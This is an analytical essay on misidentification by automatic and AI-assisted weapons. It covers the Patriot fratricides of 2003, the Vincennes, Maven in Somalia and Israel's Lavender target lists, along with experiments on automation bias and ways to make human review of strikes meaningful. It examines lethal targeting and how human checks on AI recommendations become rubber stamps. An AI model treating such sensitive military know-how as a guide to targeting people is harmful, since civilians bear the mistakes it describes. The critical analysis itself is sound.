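In a 2019 chapter, Hughes argued that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to identify targets. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and most modern image detectors rely on it. Hughes's two main reasons are that the software can't understand the context of what it detects and that people find it nearly impossible to understand how it reaches its answers. It can therefore appear to work properly when it does not, as the network that recognised the ground around MSTAR's vehicles did. Hughes adds that commanders, operators and weapons reviewers would struggle to carry out their legal duties if they could not tell what the software was responding to.

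Hughes accepts that such software could comply with the law on targeting in "some very narrow circumstances", but recommends against using it in fully autonomous weapons unless engineers can make it explainable and able to understand the context of an attack. These conditions are stricter than requiring a low error rate, because a detector could pass a test of 30,000 cases without meeting either of them.

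*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that designers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. This argument is strongest where few harmless objects appear, conditions change slowly and engineers can collect thousands of test cases, as they might for a gun that fires only at fast objects approaching a ship in open water. Many such weapons use written rules, so Hughes's objection does not apply to them.

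A sentry gun beside a village meets almost none of the conditions that keep a classifier's error rate close to its test result. Farmers and fighters can look alike there, the seasons and the enemy's tactics change, and the army may never learn whom it shot. A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine called computer vision "extremely unreliable" in situations it had never met and argued that humans should keep choosing targets. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but the November 2026 radar network still scored only 22.8% in new scenes, compared with 96.8% in familiar ones.

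## Mistaken attacks by automatic weapons and by people

Soldiers also misjudge what they see, so a detector's errors need to be compared with how often people make the same mistake. Much of the evidence comes from military investigations of accidents. The best-documented accidents involve aircraft, probably because an air force always notices when it loses one.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

Late on March 22, 2003, two British Tornado jets were flying back to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the second Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a coded identification request and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

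The system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile because the jet met its programmed criteria, which covered the many such missiles available worldwide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

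Several other safeguards failed on the same night. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the aircrew didn't know. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

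US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the contributing factors. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have changed the jet's label as its path changed.

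### A navy jet near Karbala

Commanders then had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they apparently wanted a second look before anything fired. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

On April 2, with this precaution in place, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two accounts differ on an important point.

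The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile. This agreement made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The published findings did not explain how anyone had confused a jet with a much faster missile.

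In Hawley's account, the system reported a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

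In Central Command's account, people ordered the shot because they believed a false label, whereas in Hawley's the weapon fired on that label without anyone deciding to shoot. Either way, the agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence because they used the same kind of radar and software and could easily make the same mistake.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, and Central Command decided against any punishment.

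### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. To explain how such a system could also shoot down two friendly aircraft, the board noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights and there were 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations and less than one mistaken engagement per million.

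Patriot mistakenly engaged aircraft on two of 41,000 flights, a false positive rate of about 0.005% per flight. But it fired at only 11 targets, so its precision was 82%. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the other 18% of engagements hit friendly aircraft. A commander about to fire therefore had nearly a one in five chance of being wrong, even though a pilot's chance of becoming a target on any one flight was 1 in 20,500.

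Two accidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one mistaken attack in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700.

The Defense Science Board linked the accidents to Patriot's operating procedures and the encrypted identification system. The procedures were largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but this war had more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The identification system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board recommended fixing the identification system, giving aircraft safe corridors home and letting operators control more of what the battery did.

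Part of the problem predated the war. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken labels are much more likely. Army tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets before this type of error killed anyone, but developers did not fully fix the software and crews were not warned about the problem in training.

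### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew made the error, although the ship's sensor data were largely correct.

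| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, others interpreted what they saw and heard to fit. An operator had left the identification equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas, so the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground there. The displays made matters worse because the large screens did not show height, and operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

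The recorded data gave good grounds for holding fire, but whether an automatic weapon acting on them would have done so depends on its threat pattern. The airliner was flying towards a warship in battle and did not answer radio warnings, so a weapon using criteria as broad as Patriot's might have classified it as hostile.

People also make this mistake when they identify targets by eye. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Soviet-made Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of a nearby radar aircraft knew about the helicopters but did not tell the pilots. The helicopters' transponders were on the wrong settings and responded only intermittently. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek 2014), a US Air War College paper, uses the case to compare human and machine identification. Software that matched the helicopters'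 shape against stored images might have recognised them, but it would have received the same faulty transponder signals as the pilots.

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile, and nearly hit another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic, so it was not simply a human error or a machine error.

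### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many writers cite Libya as the first place where an autonomous weapon hunted people, based on a March 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts. In 2020, forces of the government in Tripoli pursued retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It also said that users had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

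The report is evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack without a link. It does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in any particular attack, misidentified a target or killed anyone. The sentence about the pursuit also covers remotely piloted drones and doesn't specify which weapon hit whom. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The case therefore provides no evidence about error rates, though it did much to start the public argument.

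### Whether machines would misidentify fewer people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, he says, so it can wait when identification is doubtful. It can also carry sensors that outperform human eyes and combine their data faster than a person can. He adds that fear and anger would not affect its decisions, and that it would not misinterpret new information to fit an expectation, the way people aboard the Vincennes did. Arkin has designed software, which he calls an ethical governor, to block unlawful shots.

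The Tornado case gives his first point some support. The crew fired partly to save themselves, and waiting would probably have exposed the mistake. An unattended battery could have waited without risking a crew, although losing it would have left the troops it was protecting more vulnerable. But the case weakens his argument about emotion. Nobody would have fired on the Tornado without the wrong label, which came from Patriot's computer and not from fear or expectation.

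Trsek, an Air Force officer, makes the narrower claim that machines are ready to tell "things, not people" apart. He points out that fighter pilots often fire at targets 20 or 30 miles away that they can't see, relying entirely on electronic data that a computer could process at least as well. He argues that if a machine identifies targets as well as a person does, nobody should reject it on grounds of identification alone.

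In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) accepts that machines may do better than people in normal conditions but expects them to fail badly outside those conditions. He also argues that equal error rates would not mean equal risk. When a person has to approve every shot, someone can stop the weapon after its first mistake, whereas a weapon that needs no approval could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

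Estimates of how often people misidentify targets depend heavily on who does the counting. In 2021 Azmat Khan led a New York Times investigation of American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. In the Pentagon's own assessments of civilian casualties, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the sites the Times visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured there.

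The larger figures support Arkin's argument, because they suggest that armed forces overlook many of their own mistakes. But even a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would have prevented only about a third of those casualties. The rest had other causes, such as a failure to notice that civilians were near a real target.

Some human errors are not classification errors. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on a review of thousands of incidents, describes a pilot who wrongly connected information about a threat with the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them. A better image detector would not have prevented this attack, but a program that compared the pilot's target with the known positions of friendly forces might have.

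These percentages are all shares of the cases in which somebody was hurt, not rates at which soldiers misidentify people. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of civilians whom soldiers looked at and correctly left alone, which armies don't record.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Another test of the claim is whether fewer civilians die after an armed force starts using the software. Project Maven is a Pentagon program that uses image recognition to find people and vehicles in drone video and other pictures. It proposes targets but does not fire. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars published in November 2026, says the program reached the American base at Baledogle in Somalia in December 2017. The Intercept published the analysis under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

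Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The table's last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

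Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher number of deaths per strike. The change from 1 in 7 strikes to 1 in 5 could easily be chance, because a gap of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the true share had stayed the same.

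Other things changed around the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the "near certainty" rules for strikes there. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The "before" period therefore includes some months under the looser rules. A comparison starting when the rules changed would avoid this overlap, but it would include even fewer strikes.

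The counts also have problems. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it is often uncertain whether a strike was American, because several foreign forces operate in the country. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that much of its information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If the two organisations searched differently, part of the change could result from how they counted.

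Some of the harm in the later period came from ordinary human error. In April 2018 an American drone strike in Somalia killed a woman, Luul, and her young daughter, Mariam. The people watching the video had mistaken the two for one adult man. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation, which acknowledged the deaths. A comparison of harm before and after Maven should count this strike in the later period, whether or not Maven was involved.

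According to the analysis, other factors contributed, and secrecy about which strikes used AI makes firm conclusions nearly impossible. The analysis does show that Maven's supporters have no evidence from Somalia that the software reduced harm. But the figures don't rule out a reduction, since looser rules could have hidden it. Palantir, which builds Maven's main platform, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

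Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the program. The Intercept does not say that these figures apply to Somalia, whose drone footage the developers had used for the first training. Detection accuracy also doesn't measure how often the software flagged something harmless. A review of the book in Inside Story says that the program's founders mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have paid little attention to civilian casualties. Somalia is therefore a weak test of Arkin's claim, which concerns machines designed to spare civilians.

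### A vehicle near Barisha

Maven could endanger civilians even when its detection was correct. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was going home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

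The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people judged it hostile. Without the software, the three men might have driven past unnoticed. Detecting more vehicles gives people more chances to misjudge one, so better detection can cause more mistaken attacks unless the people using it also get better evidence of who is inside.

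### The school in Minab

On the first day of the US-Iran war in 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

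The strike was soon drawn into the debate about AI in targeting, but the evidence so far does not establish that AI helped choose the school. Livingstone's article reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but the developer is an outsider giving an opinion about a type of risk. A Tomahawk normally flies to a location set by planners, so if it hit the building they had selected, the mistake happened before launch.

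The school's history suggests that someone may have relied on a record from before the wall was built. Such a record could mislead an analyst as easily as a computer. Trsek considers attacking fixed targets a promising use of autonomous weapons because planners have already checked the targets, but that advantage disappears when the check is years out of date.

### What a fair comparison would need

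A fair test would give soldiers and software the same cases, with the same sensor data and the same time to decide. It would include many harmless people and objects, because the dispute is about errors on those cases. Someone other than the attackers would have to establish what each case was. The testers would then compare false positives at the same detection rate. Otherwise, any difference between soldiers and software could mainly reflect different thresholds for attacking.

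Automatic weapons should be compared with a realistic human alternative, such as a trained crew with working communications. Showing that a weapon makes fewer mistaken attacks than the Patriot crews of 2003 would prove little, because the Army's own board thought those crews' training was too limited for such a lethal system. In many cases, people using the software should also be compared with people working without it.

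Armed forces could run much of this test on recorded footage. To measure results in war, they would have to record which software each strike used, and the United States apparently doesn't. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated his death, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

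Even with good records, it would take time to learn whether software makes strikes less likely to harm civilians. If software cut the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in five to one in ten, researchers would need about 200 strikes with the software and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. All the strikes would have to take place under similar rules and in similar places.

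Comparing automatic weapons with soldiers would also require counting how many people each examines, because a more accurate weapon can still make more mistakes if its owner uses it more. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack one in 1,000 of the harmless people they examine, and a machine wrongly attacks one in 2,000. If the soldiers examine 10,000 harmless people and the machine examines 50,000, the soldiers will make about 10 mistaken attacks and the machine about 25, even though its error rate is half theirs.

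## Human approval before each shot

Armed forces often respond to worries about mistaken attacks by promising that a person will approve every attack. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that approval may not be enough to keep people in control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Whether it is enough depends on what the reviewer can see and check independently, how long the review lasts, and what the weapon does if nobody answers.

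### Which mistakes a reviewer removes

A reviewer prevents a mistaken attack only by noticing the mistake, so

mistaken attacks = false positives × (1 − share of false positives the reviewer rejects)

At a threshold of 80, the sentry gun in the earlier example shot 90 attackers and nine harmless people. Suppose an officer has to approve each shot, and rejects the shots at six of the harmless people and nine of the attackers. The gun then shoots only three harmless people, and the total harm, still counting a harmless person's death as ten times as bad as a missed attacker, falls from 100 to 49. Raising the threshold to 90 without an officer would reduce it to 40. The officer helps, but if an army lowered the threshold from 90 to 80 because someone was now checking each shot, the total harm would rise from 40 to 49.

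Tests on ordinary images won't show how many of the nine an officer will catch. An officer who mistakes only one passer-by in 100 for an attacker might still approve most of the nine, because the software has picked out the harmless people who look most like attackers. If the officer sees only the same camera image, whatever misled the software will often mislead the officer too, as happened when Omnilert's staff looked at the crisp packet. Old records can also mislead people. According to Global Security Review, people validated the strike on the school in Minab using satellite images and intelligence reviews, but the underlying intelligence was probably out of date.

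If the reviewer is overloaded or cut off and doesn't respond, a weapon that needs approval won't fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will. Suppose 100 alarms arrive, 90 of them real, and the reviewer has time for only 60. The weapon that needs approval leaves the other 40 targets alone, while the one that fires unless vetoed attacks all 40, including about four harmless people. ARI argues that supervision by veto turns into rubber-stamping in realistic conditions, because machines work faster than people can think. Reviewers can rubber-stamp approvals as well, and Lavender is the main example.

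### How Lavender produced a list of 37,000 people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting tools. They said the Lavender system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

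The software had learned from data on known members of these groups. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. It lists signs that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or changing address often. If Lavender used such signs, the war would have made them less reliable. One of Abraham's sources said Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and people who flee bombing also change address.

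Some of the training labels were doubtful too. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Training on these examples would have led the software to give high scores to civilians who communicated in similar ways.

The length of the list depended on the score threshold. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. He said that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days with too few high-scoring people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence staff.

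About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

Because the staff drew their sample from people the software had already flagged, the 90% is a precision. On a list of 37,000 people, it implies that about 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%, or from 2,600 to 5,200 people. Measured against the whole population, 3,700 errors is a false positive rate of 0.16%, close to the 0.18% of SKYNET's first random forest. SKYNET's precision was far lower because couriers were so rare. If the other 33,300 people on Lavender's list were correctly marked, its target group made up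 at least one resident in 70.

The number of errors could be higher than 3,700, because the check applied to the threshold in use at the time, and lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser standard than membership of its military wing, so a checker might have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The figure does not measure deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

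### Twenty seconds each

B. told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and checked only that the person was a man, usually by voice. The army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

This kind of check can remove wrongly marked women but not men. If a fifth of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, it would remove 740 and leave 2,960, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check would not remove any of those men.

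These errors could kill whole families because, according to the sources, the army usually bombed the men at home, often at night. Two sources said that in the first weeks officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The next table shows how much work it would take to review all 37,000 people, and how many officers would be needed to finish in 30 days if each worked 12 hours a day.

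| Time for each review | Total hours | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 52 |
| One 12-hour day | 444,000 | 1,234 |

Another of Abraham's sources defended the quick reviews, saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. This is a fair description of the last row. Before the war, officers had to cross-check evidence at length before marking someone for assassination, and few armies can spare the 1,234 analysts that would take. But reviewing each person for half an hour would have needed only 52 officers, so whether to spend far longer than 20 seconds was a question of staffing and priorities.

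### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians case by case.

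Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham describes. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre said the army had software that ranked people by their likeness to known militants, and that staff set a threshold. He also said people made the final decisions, so the more important dispute is about how carefully officers made them, and a directive that requires a check doesn't prove that anyone carried it out.

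Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless*, suggests that both accounts may be true, with the army describing what its tools are for and how the process should work, and the officers describing what happened under pressure. He notes that the air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guesses that about ten military lawyers were available to review them. This is weak support for the 20-second claim, because it would leave about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target, and those 100 hours came before the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that armies need not have a lawyer review every target, and that claims by unnamed sources deserve caution.

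*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, it attributes the use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. The Jerusalem Post's summary of that investigation says analysts vetted the software's recommendations before a senior officer added them to a target bank. But that passage concerns tunnels, rockets and similar targets, so it doesn't show how officers reviewed lists of people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot verify the claims without access to the systems. It adds that the large number of strikes makes a thorough analysis of every target less likely.

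If Abraham's sources are right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. The officers came to trust the software, but the army had also told them they did not have to check the reasons for its output. Training them to be more sceptical would have changed little under that policy.

### Experiments with machine advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine can change someone's mind. Volunteers played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a random answer, which contradicted the volunteer's half the time. The volunteer could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a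 missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135 | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI, but the volunteers had little chance of discovering that it was unreliable. They never learned whether they had been right. The robot disagreed with them in six of the 12 rounds, and two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time would disagree in about five. Those who changed their minds had also started out unsure, with confidence ratings of about 50 out of 100. The experiment shows what people do when they can no longer look at the evidence,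 in a game that was not meant to resemble real military procedures.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side, and the evidence stayed on the screen. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this overreliance levelled off among people who knew the most.

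Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed for a correct answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

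The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft in practice rounds (77% correct against 52%) and knew more about AI. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for both differences, but the comparison can't prove that West Point's training caused it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much larger problem than trust. That figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include people who were right from the start, received correct advice and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which gives 1,560 trials with advice, about as many as the 1,592 in their analysis.

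The largest of these studies of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was largest when many civilians might be harmed, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

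This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it doesn't show that they catch its mistakes. A reviewer may trust software less than a colleague and still approve too many wrong targets from both. Extra detail that makes people more willing to approve a recommendation is useful only if the recommendation is right. Answering a researcher's questions is also very different from approving dozens of targets a day while commanders demand more. One reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching.

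In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. But people may not notice when advice has influenced them, so their reports are weak evidence. The Australian Army Research Centre instead monitored people's choices in realistic simulations, and its findings suggest that people may sometimes give a support tool's data no weight.

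Relying on a machine can also be sensible. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes 40 clinicians whose accuracy in examining knee scans rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI, although automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes. An army that discouraged all reliance on software would lose such improvements.

### Making the review useful

The robot game and the aircraft task suggest that people resist bad advice much better when they can look at the evidence again. More than half of the answers changed in the robot game and fewer than a fifth in the aircraft task, though the rates aren't strictly comparable because the two teams counted different things. For a weapon, the most useful evidence would come from outside the data that the classifier used. RUSI recommends confirming identifications with other kinds of intelligence, such as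 phone signals or human sources.

The best check also depends on which mistakes are common. If B. was right that most of Lavender's errors involved phones that had changed hands, officers needed to check who was carrying the phone. They were already listening to voices, and comparing them with an earlier recording of the suspect might have revealed that a son or brother had the phone. Israel may have had no such recording of many junior militants, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Without a recording, the officer could not verify the target and should have rejected it.

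Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or giving it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in a study of meal planning. But the volunteers in the robot experiments recorded their own answers before the robot disagreed, and they still usually changed them. Forming a first opinion probably helps less when the reviewer can't go back to the evidence. Reminding people of their responsibility may not help either. In a study of hiring decisions that BrainFacts describes, telling users that the final choice was theirs did not reduce the bias, but showing them several ratings instead of one overall score did.

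A minimum review time is easy to enforce, since software can keep the approval button locked. An officer could still spend half an hour staring at the same score, so the rule's more dependable effect is to limit the number of attacks:

maximum targets per day = reviewers × hours worked by each ÷ hours per review

Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend half an hour on each target could approve at most 160 targets a day. This limit matters because software can increase the number of mistakes without increasing the error rate, by proposing more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 targets a year and a system that proposes 50 a day. If 10% of each were wrong, the team would make ten mistakes a year and the system 1,825. Shereshevsky also worries about the correctly identified targets, because an army that can suddenly attack far more lawful targets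 may cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

A second reviewer, like a second detector, helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If each reviewer independently catches half of the errors, the number of people wrongly marked falls from 3,700 to 1,850 after the first review and to 925 after the second. If both miss the same errors, as the two Patriot batteries did with the jet near Karbala, the second review leaves all 1,850 marked. Giving the second reviewer different data and hiding the first reviewer's answer would make their errors less alike.

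Reviewers also tend to become less careful when a system is nearly always right. A 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An army could counter this by planting false targets among the real ones, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to test their screeners. The false targets would give reviewers a reason to keep looking and show how often they wrongly approve a shot. By the rule of three, an officer who rejects all 30 of 30 planted targets probably misses fewer than 10% of such cases.

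The planted cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes. If all of them had been women, Lavender's reviewers could have scored 100% by doing what B. described. The software must also prevent attacks on planted targets that reviewers approve.

### Meaningful human control in practice

Campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but states disagree about what the law should demand. One fairly concrete working version requires that the reviewer have evidence that could contradict the classifier's label, time to examine it and the authority to refuse, and that the weapon hold its fire until the reviewer answers. Testers could then plant targets that should be refused and check whether the reviewer refuses them.

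Officers who approve every man on a list would fail this test, because a filter that automatically selected men would produce the same attacks. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgement can become procedural when armies measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. Armies make this more likely when they reward officers for the number of targets they approve but never for correct refusals.

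### Defences that leave no time

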